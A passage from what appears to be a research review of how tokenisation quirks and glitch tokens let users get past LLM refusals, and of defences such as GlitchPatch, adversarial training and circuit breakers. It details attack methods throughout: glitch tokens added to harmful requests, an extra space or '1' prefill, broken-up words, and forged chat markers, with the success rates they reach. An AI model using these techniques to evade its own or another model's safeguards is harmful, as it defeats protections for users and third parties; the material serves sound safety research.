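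The examples in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* support this doubt. Llama-2-7B-Chat counted seven letters in "Bitmap", which has six, and the 13B version counted 11 in "findViewById", which has 12. Both terms are common in programming. GPT-3.5 Turbo misspelt "hierarchy", which is not a rare word. GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive term, which the study counted as a glitch, although safety training is a much more likely cause than under-training.

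The same study found that its glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the text in three large collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, which it presents as a reason to take them seriously. But under-trained tokens should be almost absent from ordinary text, so many of these tokens were probably not under-trained. The two Llama 2 chat models also shared only about a third of their glitch tokens, although they have the same tokeniser and, according to the study, the same training data. If rarity in training were the main cause of glitches, their glitch tokens should overlap more.

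So Land and Bartolo's range is the better estimate of how many tokens are severely under-trained, though the share is higher in some models with large or extended vocabularies. The 12 to 20% figure measures how often models fail simple tasks with strings. These failures still matter to users. When Tang and colleagues tested a sample of these tokens on practical tasks (answering questions about a name, copying text exactly and completing an identifier in code), models failed at least one task on 71% of them. Models would presumably fail on some normal tokens too.

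### Testing a model through an API

Someone with only API access can't read a model's embeddings but can ask it to repeat strings. It is difficult, though, to know which strings are single tokens. OpenAI publishes its tokenisers, so the GlitchHunter study could run its tasks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 without the weights. The published GPT-4 tokeniser also let Land and Bartolo start with tokens that were under-trained in open-weight models with the same vocabulary.

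Land and Bartolo's prompt asks the model to reformat code containing a list of passwords, which include the suspect tokens, and to copy every password exactly, however strange it looks. They found that this prompt produced fewer false alarms than others, perhaps because a model is less likely to tidy up text when it is part of a program.

For Claude 2, they had a tokeniser from Anthropic's developer software but no related open-weight model. They looked for long tokens that form part of even longer ones, because such tokens often go unused when the tokeniser merges them into the longer ones. Some of these caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which apparently has a different tokeniser.

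The strings a closed model fails to repeat can reveal which tokeniser it uses. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are under-trained in Llama 2, which fitted other evidence that Mistral had built it from Llama 2 70B. The "large" model instead failed on strings from Mistral's own open-weight models.

The security scanner garak automates a simple version of such a test with 100 potential glitch tokens. A pass means little if the model has a different tokeniser, because the strings may then split into ordinary tokens. A failure is also hard to interpret, because an API tester who sees only the answer cannot tell an under-trained token from one the model knows but can't spell.

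## Rare tokens as a way past refusals, and how they are repaired

When an under-trained token makes a model garble a username, the error is usually only a nuisance. The token becomes a safety problem if adding it to a harmful request makes the model less likely to refuse.

### Glitch tokens in optimised attacks

Some evidence for this comes from automated search. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran searches similar to GCG with several goals besides jailbreaking, such as making a chatbot repeat its system prompt or promise a refund. When they counted the tokens in the resulting strings, they found that certain tokens kept recurring, although one might expect a nearly random mixture.

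The frequent tokens in the attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat included brackets and other punctuation, which can make a prompt look like code, and "INST", a piece of the marker that separates user from assistant. Five longer tokens, which Geiping and colleagues describe as glitch tokens, were also common: "Mediabestanden", "oreferrer", "springframework", "WorldCat" and "Webachiv". When a user asks Llama-2-7B-Chat to repeat "Mediabestanden", it can answer "hello world".

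The researchers hadn't looked for glitch tokens. They found them while searching for strings that would change the model's behaviour, which suggests that the tokens help. But the counts cover every goal the researchers tried, and they don't show how removing the tokens affects an attack. Attacks also succeeded when the search was limited to Chinese tokens or to non-alphabetic ones, and neither set contains any of the five. Success could be much rarer under such limits, though. One non-alphabetic string got the false refund 9.75% of the time, while most strings built from ASCII tokens got it every time.

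The label "glitch token" is also doubtful for at least one of the five. Spring is a widely used Java framework, so "springframework" may appear often in the code Llama 2 was trained on. The search may have picked this token because it makes a prompt look like a program.

### Why an unfamiliar token might weaken a refusal

Forum users had suspected a link between glitch tokens and unsafe behaviour since the early work on GPT-3. The LessWrong post *nokens a potential method of investigating glitch tokens* calls the token " petertodd" "the simplest known way" to elicit behaviour that ChatGPT's training was meant to remove, at least until a patch stopped it. The post proposes searching for other input vectors with the same effect.

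An under-trained token could have this effect because its embedding is unlike anything the rest of the model learned to process. *GlitchProber* compared 6,425 glitch tokens in Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same number of normal ones. The glitch tokens produced unusual attention patterns and more scattered activations, with the largest differences from about layer 19 of 32 onward. Such a disturbance could disrupt refusals. Arditi and colleagues' nonsense string, for example, suppressed the refusal direction and drew attention away from the harmful request. However, *GlitchProber* only used prompts in which the model had to repeat a token, so its results don't show how glitch tokens affect refusals.

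The disturbance also has to leave the request intelligible. If an attacker replaces the key word with a token the model can't process, the model may fail to identify the request. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the request in plain words and adding the glitch token to it. Whether the model refuses depends heavily on the first few tokens of its answer, so a small disturbance might be enough to prevent a refusal without obscuring the request.

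This explanation would apply to many kinds of odd text, not only under-trained tokens. A proper test would compare the model's responses to the same harmful requests with a glitch token added, with an equally strange string of familiar tokens added, and with nothing added.

### Success rates of 96% and 23%

Tang and colleagues reported in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that glitch tokens readily bypass safety training. Across the models they evaluated, the rate of unsafe answers averaged 96.36% before repair and 2.87% after. They also reported that the tokens transferred between model families and tokenisers, and worked against commercial models and moderation systems. They informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

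In a later paper, *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues found a far lower rate of unsafe answers, an average of 23.4% across three models. They wrote 1,000 harmful prompts for each model and put a glitch token in each prompt. Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to 30.9% of the prompts, Qwen3.8-27B to 22.1% and Llama-3.1-70B to 17.3%. GPT-5.6-Terra judged the answers and agreed with two human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100.

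The choice of tokens probably explains much of the gap. For *GlitchPatch*, the researchers drew tokens at random from everything their detection tests had flagged, including tokens whose only failing is that the model miscounts their letters. Many of these are probably well trained. An attacker would instead pick the tokens that work best, or try several. If every random token had an independent 23.4% chance of success, a dozen tries would be enough to match the earlier figure:

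1 − (1 − 0.234)^12 ≈ 0.96

The abstract of *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* doesn't say how the researchers chose their tokens or how many tries they made per request. It refers to "straightforward exploitation methods" in the plural, so the attacks may have involved more than inserting a token. Differences in the models and the judging could also explain some of the gap.

The safety test in *GlitchPatch* did not include the same prompts without a glitch token, and the abstract of the earlier paper gives no such baseline either. Neither headline rate therefore shows how much the token adds, because each also counts any requests the model would have answered without it.

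*GlitchPatch* does contain a partial substitute for the missing run. Its repair changes how the software encodes the glitch string but leaves the text alone, so the model receives the same prompt in more familiar tokens. This lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 23.4% to 6.1%. The repair doesn't cover every token, and some of the remaining 6.1% must come from tokens it left unchanged. Suppose that these were 15% of the total and still produced unsafe answers 23.4% of the time. Then the rate r for the repaired prompts follows from

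0.15 × 23.4% + 0.85 × r = 6.1%

which gives r ≈ 3%. So the models probably refused or safely answered nearly all of these prompts once the strange string was in tokens they could read. This is the best available evidence that the token itself weakens refusals, and that a strange-looking string is not enough.

GlitchPatch deliberately splits glitch strings into familiar tokens, and refusals mostly return. This makes the reported transfer between tokenisers puzzling, because a string that is one token for Llama may be four tokens for Qwen, and those four are likely to be familiar. If the string still works on a model with a different tokeniser, either it happens to split into pieces that are also under-trained, or something else is helping, such as the wording around it.

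### One extra space

Even a common token can make a model misbehave if it appears in the wrong place. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*. A mistake in another experiment added a space to the end of Vicuna-7B's chat template, after the label that introduces the assistant's answer, and Vicuna began to comply with harmful requests. They then tested the added space on 14 open-weight models, with 100 harmful requests each.

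| Model | Harmful answers, normal template | With one extra space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22% | 79% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

In these figures, any answer without a standard refusal phrase counts as harmful. The researchers checked 80 answers by hand and agreed with 74 of the labels.

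Lin and colleagues suggest that the tokeniser explains this. Byte-pair encoding usually merges a space into the word after it, so a space is rarely a token on its own. When they tokenised 10,000 samples of web text with Llama 2's tokeniser, the token after a lone space was a number 96% of the time. A lone space at the start of an answer may therefore lead the model to write "1" and begin a numbered list, which is an unlikely way to start a refusal.

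The first tokens of the answers fit this account for some models. With the extra space, Vicuna began its answers with a number 82% of the time, Mistral 97% and Guanaco 98%, and none of them did so without it. But Llama-7B never began with a number and still gave harmful answers to 92% of the requests. For models like this, the space must divert the answer in some other way.

None of this requires an under-trained token. Vicuna and Llama-2-7B use the same tokeniser, yet the space broke Vicuna's refusals completely and had no effect on Llama-2-7B, so the difference has to come from their training. Lin and colleagues also searched Vicuna's whole vocabulary for the most effective single token to add. The search was unstable, but the tokens it chose most often were ordinary letters and punctuation marks. The best of them, the letter "e", succeeded on 81% of requests, which was still less than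 the space.

The extra character is a very short prefill, because the attacker has to write the first token of the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo both resisted a space, but a "1" in the same position raised the attack's success rate from 0 to 28% on Claude and from 19% to 58% on GPT-3.5. The word "Sure" worked on 68% of requests with Claude, but on only 14% with GPT-3.5. The attack requires a service that lets users start the answer or edit the template.

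### Ordinary words in unusual pieces

A tokeniser always splits the same text in the same way, but the vocabulary usually allows other splits. A ten-letter word has nine gaps between letters, and each gap can be a boundary or not, so there are 2^9 = 512 ways to split it if the vocabulary contains all the pieces. Models can often understand these alternatives, according to earlier work cited by Tang and colleagues, but safety training seems to carry over to them less well. An attacker can therefore search for a way to split a harmful request so that the model understands it but does not refuse, or use such a split to strengthen another attack.

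The most likely reason that broken-up words get past refusals is mismatched generalisation. Misspellings in the pretraining text may teach a model to read words in unusual pieces, while its safety training may include no such examples. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* found no deliberately broken-up words in three public safety-training datasets. It then made small character changes to harmful prompts that kept them readable but split their most important words into pieces. After these changes, five small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families no longer began with a refusal token for 80 to 100% of the prompts they had originally refused. A model can still refuse in its next sentence, so a different first token does not guarantee a harmful answer.

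Splitting a word weakens refusals here, whereas in *GlitchPatch* splitting a glitch string restored them. The two results are compatible if refusals depend on how well the model has learned the tokens it receives in that context. A model learns a common word best as a single token, but it learns the pieces of a string like "fortawesome" better than the whole.

An attacker who wants to change only how the text is split into tokens has to supply the token numbers directly, which is easy for someone running an open-weight model. A chat user's text always goes through the normal tokeniser, so the user has to change the characters instead.

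### Broken characters and special markers

When a token holds only part of a character, a model can interpret it only together with the neighbouring tokens. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025) paired incomplete tokens that rarely occur together and found that models were much more likely to hallucinate when given these pairs. Encoding the same phrases with different tokens reduced hallucinations in Llama 3.1 by 90%.

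This attack uses a rare combination of two tokens, each of which could be well trained separately. In practice the individual tokens may also be under-trained, because Land and Bartolo found that many partial characters are under-trained leftovers from merging. Jang and colleagues measured hallucinations, so their result is not evidence that such pairs bypass refusals.

Unlike under-trained tokens, the special tokens that separate one speaker from another appear in every training conversation. Attackers use them because they have a strong, well-learned effect on the model. If the software converts a marker typed by a user into the real special token, the user can make part of a message look as if the system or the assistant wrote it. Such attacks have bypassed both the safety training of online models and the moderation filters around them.

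Removing special tokens from user messages is only a partial defence, because an attacker can replace a marker with ordinary tokens whose embeddings are close to it. The searches by Geiping and colleagues found strings that resembled Llama 2's markers but did not match them exactly. In another experiment, they blocked the tokens for the name "Sam Altman" and found a different string that Llama-2-13B-Chat treated as the name. The same method could in principle imitate a banned marker, though in their tests such imitations worked no better than searching directly for the desired behaviour.

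| Attack | What is unusual | Does it need an under-trained token? | What the attacker must control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glitch token in a request | The token itself | Probably for the strongest effects | User message |
| Extra space or character | Its position at the start of the answer | No | Template or prefill |
| Unusual segmentation | The way familiar text is cut | No | Token numbers, or spelling |
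| Improbable byte pairs | The combination of two tokens | No, but the tokens may be under-trained | User message |
| Special tokens | The person who wrote the marker | No | A message in which markers keep their meaning |

Most of these attacks would therefore survive even if a developer fixed every under-trained token.

### Repairs inside the model

Researchers have proposed four ways to repair glitch tokens in a trained model, three of which change what happens inside it.

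GlitchProber corrects activations while the model runs. It looks for neurons in the later layers that are either active for at least 99% of normal tokens or inactive for at least 99% of them. When a glitch token pushes one of these neurons out of its usual state, GlitchProber moves the neuron's activation back towards normal. In the original tests on five models, this repaired 50.06% of glitch tokens on average.

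Constant monitoring slows a model down. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) found that a simple version of GlitchProber cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's speed from 66 to 12 tokens per second. Tang and colleagues measured a slowdown of only about 9%, so the effect evidently depends on how well the software is written. Corrections can also damage normal behaviour. GlitchProber reduced Yi-6B-Chat's score on a school mathematics test from 40.7% to 11.2%, although it made little difference to most of the other models.

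GlitchEdit repairs glitch tokens by changing their embeddings. It needs no further training, and it does not slow the model down because each edited embedding replaces the old one. Tang and colleagues used this repair in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, where unsafe answers fell to 2.87%.

GlitchCleaner leaves the embeddings alone and adds a small trained module to some of the later layers. The module uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents a change to a large weight matrix W as the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

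W′ = W + λ · (α / r) · A B

Here r is the width of the thin matrices and α sets the size of the change. Fan and colleagues set both to 4. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, A and B then contain 32,768 numbers in total, compared with nearly 17 million in W. The gate λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so other prompts go through the original model.

Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner repaired 86.88% of glitch tokens on average across five models. However, they appear to have trained and tested the module on the same tokens with the same prompts, so it could have done well by memorising the correct repetitions. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, which used ten other models, GlitchCleaner repaired 70.7%.

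They also describe the repair as lossless, since the gate stays closed for prompts without glitch tokens. But Gemma-2b-it's mathematics score fell from 11.0% to 9.3% and its general knowledge score rose from 38.1% to 40.3%, so the gate must have opened on some of those questions. This is likely in a model with almost 30,000 glitch tokens by their count. The average scores across the five models hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same glitch tokens did more harm, reducing the average mathematics score from 31.4% to 25.5%.

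### Replacing the token before the model reads it

The most obvious way to repair a glitch token from outside the model is to delete the merge rule that creates it, so that the tokeniser leaves the string in smaller pieces. When Tang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, it broke more tokens than it repaired. It repaired 36.8% of the glitch tokens (about 8,100) but caused 9.7% of the far more numerous normal tokens (about 10,300) to fail.

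Removing the rule for a glitch token can break normal tokens that the tokeniser builds from it. In Qwen3.8-27B, the tokeniser builds "Infrastructure" from the leftover piece "rastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", the model receives the longer word as three unfamiliar pieces and fails the tests on it.

GlitchPatch leaves the tokeniser unchanged and edits its output, using a lookup table to replace each known glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells exactly the same bytes. "Infrastructure" remains a single token, because GlitchPatch replaces the glitch token "rastructure" only when it appears separately in the tokeniser's output.

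The difficult part is choosing the best replacement. For each glitch token g, the program lists the ways of writing the same string with normal tokens, uses a quick estimate to pick the eight most promising, and tests them on the model. It scores a replacement p on 12 test prompts about repeating, spelling and counting:

U(g, p) = N_fix / 12 − 2 · N_reg / m₊ − 0.02 · Δ / 8

N_fix is the number of failed prompts that now succeed, N_reg is the number of successful prompts that now fail, m₊ is the number that succeeded before the change, and Δ is the number of extra tokens. If the model originally passes six prompts and a replacement fixes five, breaks one and adds two tokens, the score is 5/12 − 2/6 − 0.005, or about 0.08, just above the threshold of 0.05. If it broke two prompts, the score would be negative and the program would reject the replacement. Replacements must also pass separate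 checks before they enter the table.

This selection accounts for much of the method's success. Tang and colleagues repaired 38 to 44% of glitch tokens on three models when they replaced each token with the two pieces the tokeniser had merged to form it, and 85 to 89% when they chose the best replacement for each token.

### Comparing the four repairs

Tang and colleagues tested all four repairs under the same conditions. The table's figures for unsafe answers come from the three models in their safety test, and the others are averages over all ten models.

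| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Unsafe answers | Preparation time | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 23.4% | | |
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.6% | 21.2% | 2.2 hours | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.4% | 8.8% | 4.3 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | Small added module | 70.7% | 15.6% | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | Tokens in the input | 85.1% | 6.1% | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

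The researchers designed two of the four methods themselves, so an outside comparison would be useful. GlitchPatch also leads on practical tasks that differ from the tests used to build its table. On questions about names, exact copying and code completion with glitch strings, it raised accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, while GlitchCleaner reached 57.9%.

Fixing more tokens does not always make a model safer. GlitchCleaner fixed more tokens than GlitchEdit but left almost twice as many unsafe answers. Tang and colleagues say GlitchEdit targets unsafe behaviour directly, while GlitchCleaner trains a model to repeat strings correctly. Teaching a model to repeat a token evidently does not always remove the token's effect on refusals.

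GlitchPatch never replaces a normal token, so tests on normal tokens must give the same results as before, and its rate of new failures among them was zero. Prompts that contain a replaced token provide a better check. GlitchPatch changed 489 prompts across four general benchmarks, which corrected five wrong answers and made two right answers wrong.

These averages are less reassuring if an attacker is looking for tokens that still work. In Qwen3.8-27B, GlitchPatch failed to fix 3,681 of the 29,451 glitch tokens. About 1,500 of those had no usable replacement, mostly because they were single bytes or very short pieces. The safety test drew its tokens at random, but an attacker could test the unfixed tokens and keep the most effective ones. The developer also has to rebuild the table whenever the weights change, including after fine-tuning, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave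 it out.

### Preventing the problem

Geiping and colleagues regard glitch tokens as purely the result of too little oversight when developers build the tokeniser. They note that a model has no practical need for a short way to write strings from repetitive web pages. Auditing the vocabulary, or building it from better data, would keep such strings out. Building it from text that resembles the model's own training data also helps, as Pythia's low count of under-trained tokens suggests.

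More training may also help. Using their test, Fan and colleagues counted 2,539 glitch tokens in version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1,020 in version 0.3. They attribute such declines to larger and broader training data, although the two versions may differ in other ways.

Even a tokeniser built from the right data contains leftovers. The merges that produced " TheNitromeFan" in GPT-2 also produced " TheNitrome", which almost never appears without "Fan" after it. Developers can easily remove some unused tokens. Valid UTF-8 text uses only 243 of the 256 possible bytes, and Land and Bartolo found models whose vocabularies include exactly those 243. Others, such as Llama 2 and Gemma, include every byte, even those that duplicate an existing character token and can never appear. Leftovers like "rastructure" are harder to remove because the tokeniser builds longer words from them.

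*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues that developers should include the tokeniser in adversarial testing, audit it, track its versions and handle special tokens carefully. They should do this before the main training, because any faults in the vocabulary at that point persist through training into the finished product.

A provider can also filter what users send. The filter should check token numbers as well as text, because the same letters can become different tokens depending on the characters around them. Blocking the few hundred severely under-trained tokens in a typical model would affect very few honest users, but blocking every token that fails a repetition, spelling or counting test would be far too strict. At least one such token appears in 7.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, averaged across Tang and colleagues' ten models.

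## Defences trained into the model

Repairing glitch tokens does not prevent jailbreaks that use ordinary words. Researchers have tried to prevent these by retraining models in several ways or changing how models generate answers. Many of these defences looked nearly perfect in the papers that introduced them but failed when other researchers attacked them.

### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

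A defence that stops a fixed list of published jailbreaks may stop few others. Adaptive attacks are a harder test, because the attacker knows how the defence works and keeps adjusting the attack until it succeeds. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran such attacks on 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

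| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of the best adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts internal states behind harmful output | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected commands | every case tested |
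| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected commands | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Gives a detector model a secret test task | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The study is strong evidence that researchers test defences too gently, but it covers few defences against jailbreaks. It tested only RPO and circuit breakers against harmful requests from the user, and the other ten against prompt injections.

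The attacks came from gradient-based search, a model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search run by a language model, and more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. Every challenge was beaten by at least one person. On the subset of challenges that the automated search also attempted, it succeeded 69% of the time.

A broken defence can still slow attackers down. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of the contestants' submissions worked against MELON, compared with 11.1% without the defence. PromptGuard showed no such benefit on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 23.8% of submissions worked with it and 9.3% without it. These rates are noisy because contestants varied widely in skill. Nasr and colleagues ignored the resources an attack required because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They also point out that a failed attack never proves a defence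 sound, since a better attacker may succeed.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training began with image classifiers. The developer attacks the model, trains it to withstand those attacks, then attacks the updated model again. Training looks for weights θ that solve

min_θ E_x [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ) ]

where x is a harmful request, δ is the attacker's change to it, and L is a loss that is high when the model complies. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The model learns to resist only the kinds of change that the inner search tries.

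R2D2, an early form of adversarial training for language models, runs GCG during training. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared an R2D2 model with an ordinary chat model, both based on Mistral-7B. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests to the R2D2 model and 88.7% of requests to the ordinary one. But PAIR, which writes readable prompts, succeeded on 59.9% and 69.5%, respectively. The R2D2 model also scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of chat quality, while the ordinary model scored 7.6, though other differences in training may explain part of that gap.

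Commercial models show a similar pattern. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried three well-known persona prompts on 100 harmful requests, with five tries per request. None of the prompts worked on GPT-4o, and the best worked for only one request on Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests did better, with 7 successes on GPT-4o and 5 on Claude Sonnet 4. The persona prompts probably failed because developers have trained these models against fixed personas. With 36 tries per request, a disguise called SeqBreak worked for 98 requests on GPT-4o and 60 on Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests with the same number of tries worked for 8 and 6, respectively.

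*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender against each other, so that the defender isn't trained on a stale list of attacks. It reports a 17.33% gain in safety over a defender trained against a static attacker. The Qwen models kept or improved their ability to follow instructions, while Llama's declined slightly.

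### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, calculated that R2D2, which runs GCG inside the training loop, needs 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training. Their alternative, latent adversarial training (LAT), attacks the activations instead of the text. It adds a change of limited size at four layers to push the model towards a harmful answer, and adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway. Activations, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts, so gradients find strong attacks quickly. Combined with similar attacks on the embeddings, LAT took nine times as many passes as refusal training.

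On Llama-3-8B, this combination reduced PAIR's success rate to 3.3%, from 14.3% with refusal training alone. The success rate of prefill attacks fell from 13.5% to 6.8%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 63.9% to 61.3%. The researchers still found some jailbreaks by hand, and human red-teamers later broke a LAT model on three-quarters of requests.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* why such a model can resist GCG but fail against a request put in the past tense. Training searches thoroughly around each example, but it has too few examples to cover the ways people phrase things. To find the missing phrasings, they gave a harmful answer to a diffusion language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text, and had it write prompts likely to come before that answer. This method is called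 inpainting. Their defence, distributional adversarial training (DAT), trains on these prompts while also attacking the embeddings.

| Added training on Llama-3-8B | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any of five attacks | XSTest requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Attacks on embeddings only | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
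| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

XSTest is a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. Both parts of DAT matter. With the inpainted prompts alone, best-of-N sampling still succeeded on 88% of requests. In a separate series of runs, using 16 inpainted prompts per request instead of one reduced inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the average loss on generated prompts is within 2Mε of the average on real ones. Here M is a limit on the loss's absolute value, and ε is how much the generated prompts differ from real ones on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This helps explain why varied prompts are useful, but nobody can measure ε for every way of asking for something harmful. DAT's 32% also comes from a test that used different requests but the same method that supplied its training prompts, so an attack designed to beat DAT could well do better.

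### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers interfere with the harmful answer itself, whatever prompt led to it. Zou and colleagues trained models on two sets of text. For a harmful text x_s, the loss is

L_s = max(0, cos(h_new(x_s), h_old(x_s)))

where h_old and h_new are the activations before and after training. The loss reaches zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, and the model then tends to produce nonsense instead of the harmful answer. For a harmless text x_r, a second loss keeps the activations where they were:

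L_r = |h_new(x_r) − h_old(x_r)|

Training starts with all the weight on L_s and ends with equal weight on both. The harmful set contains answers with the requests removed, so that the model's existing refusals don't interfere.

In the first tests, circuit breakers cut the average success rate on Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8% across nine attacks and a test with plain requests. The success rate of prefill attacks fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, while the model's MT-Bench score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. The defence also resisted gibberish suffixes prepared in advance. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), which generates such suffixes in bulk, broke a circuit-breaker version of Llama-2-7B on only 10 of 520 requests.

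In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated one of the original tests of circuit breakers, an attack that changes the embeddings directly. They used a better optimiser and a sensible starting text, and checked up to 20 answers per request. The attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 9.6% to 100%. The attack requires the model's weights, and it also broke every ordinary model they tried. The result is therefore good evidence against circuit breakers as protection for open-weight models, but weaker evidence about closed ones.

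Text-only attacks have also succeeded. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) automated Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several messages.

| Attack on circuit breakers | Success rate | Tested by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine attacks and plain requests, average | 3.8% | Zou and colleagues |
| Human red-teamers | 51.7% | Li and colleagues |
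| Automated Crescendo | 54.2% of attempts | *A Representation Engineering Perspective* |
| Best-of-N sampling | 56% | Hu and colleagues |
| Inpainting | 92% | Hu and colleagues |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 100% | Nasr and colleagues |

The tests used different requests and judges, so small differences between their results mean little. But best-of-N and inpainting weren't designed to defeat circuit breakers, which suggests that the original set of attacks was too narrow as well as too weak.

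### Recovering after a harmful start

Circuit breakers leave the model producing nonsense. Recovery training instead teaches it to stop a harmful answer after starting it. The simplest version trains the model on answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. Qi and colleagues used this method to counter shallow safety training.

The training determines how far into an answer this works. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained this way by giving it the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer to continue. It refused 47 to 61% of the time on four sets of requests, while the original model almost never did. Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper describes as strongly trained in this respect, refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens.

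Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, gave the model a way to start again. It can write a special reset token, and the software then deletes everything before it. The supervised stage minimises

−log p(reset, y₊ | x, start of y₋) − log p(y₊ | x)

where y₊ is a safe answer to x and y₋ an unsafe one. The loss does not reward the model for writing the unsafe start, only for getting out of it. By itself this stage did little, because the trained Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of the safety tests. A second stage, which trained on pairs of better and worse answers, raised that to 49.9%. Unsafe answers fell to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets.

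The model sometimes uses its reset token to delete a safe start to an answer. On the safety tests, the first useful token arrived about a second later, and the output of useful tokens fell by about 12%. Slightly lowering the reset token's score removed most of this slowdown, but lowering it a lot doubled the rate of unsafe answers. Anyone running a downloaded model can also lower the score, or ban the token altogether.

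*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) trains the model to name the kind of violation in its answer and give the number of tokens to delete, so the model keeps the earlier, harmless part.

### Intervening while the model writes

Other defences check or change the computation during the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* uses the template tokens that introduce an assistant's message. Safety training teaches a model to refuse just after these tokens, so inserting them in the middle of an answer can make it refuse. About every 100 tokens, the software copies the conversation, adds these tokens to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more. If the model refuses there, the software stops the original answer. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

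A faster variant skips the extra writing and runs a simple classifier on the activations at the inserted tokens. It stopped nearly all harmful continuations on the open-weight models tested, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. Using the activations at the answer's own last token worked much less well.

SafeProbing relies on a similar idea. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* that jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after a harmful answer. At a random fifth of the generation steps, SafeProbing appends "Note that this is" to the unfinished answer and measures how likely a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". It stops the answer if the average loss over those words falls below 2, a typical probability of about 14% per token. Across seven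 attacks, this raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral-7B.

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, don't look for harm at all. They measure how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens, compared with how widely it did so while reading the prompt. When attention stays unusually diffuse, TERM weakens what one layer adds to the activations:

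new update = ω · old update, with ω = max(−1, 1 − βC)

C is a running average of the attention signal, and β sets the strength of the response. If C is large enough, ω becomes negative, which reverses the update. TERM blocked an average of 97% of harmful requests on one of its three main models and 98% on another, again across seven attacks. Harmless answers can also produce diffuse attention, so the signal is only a loose guide to when the model needs correcting.

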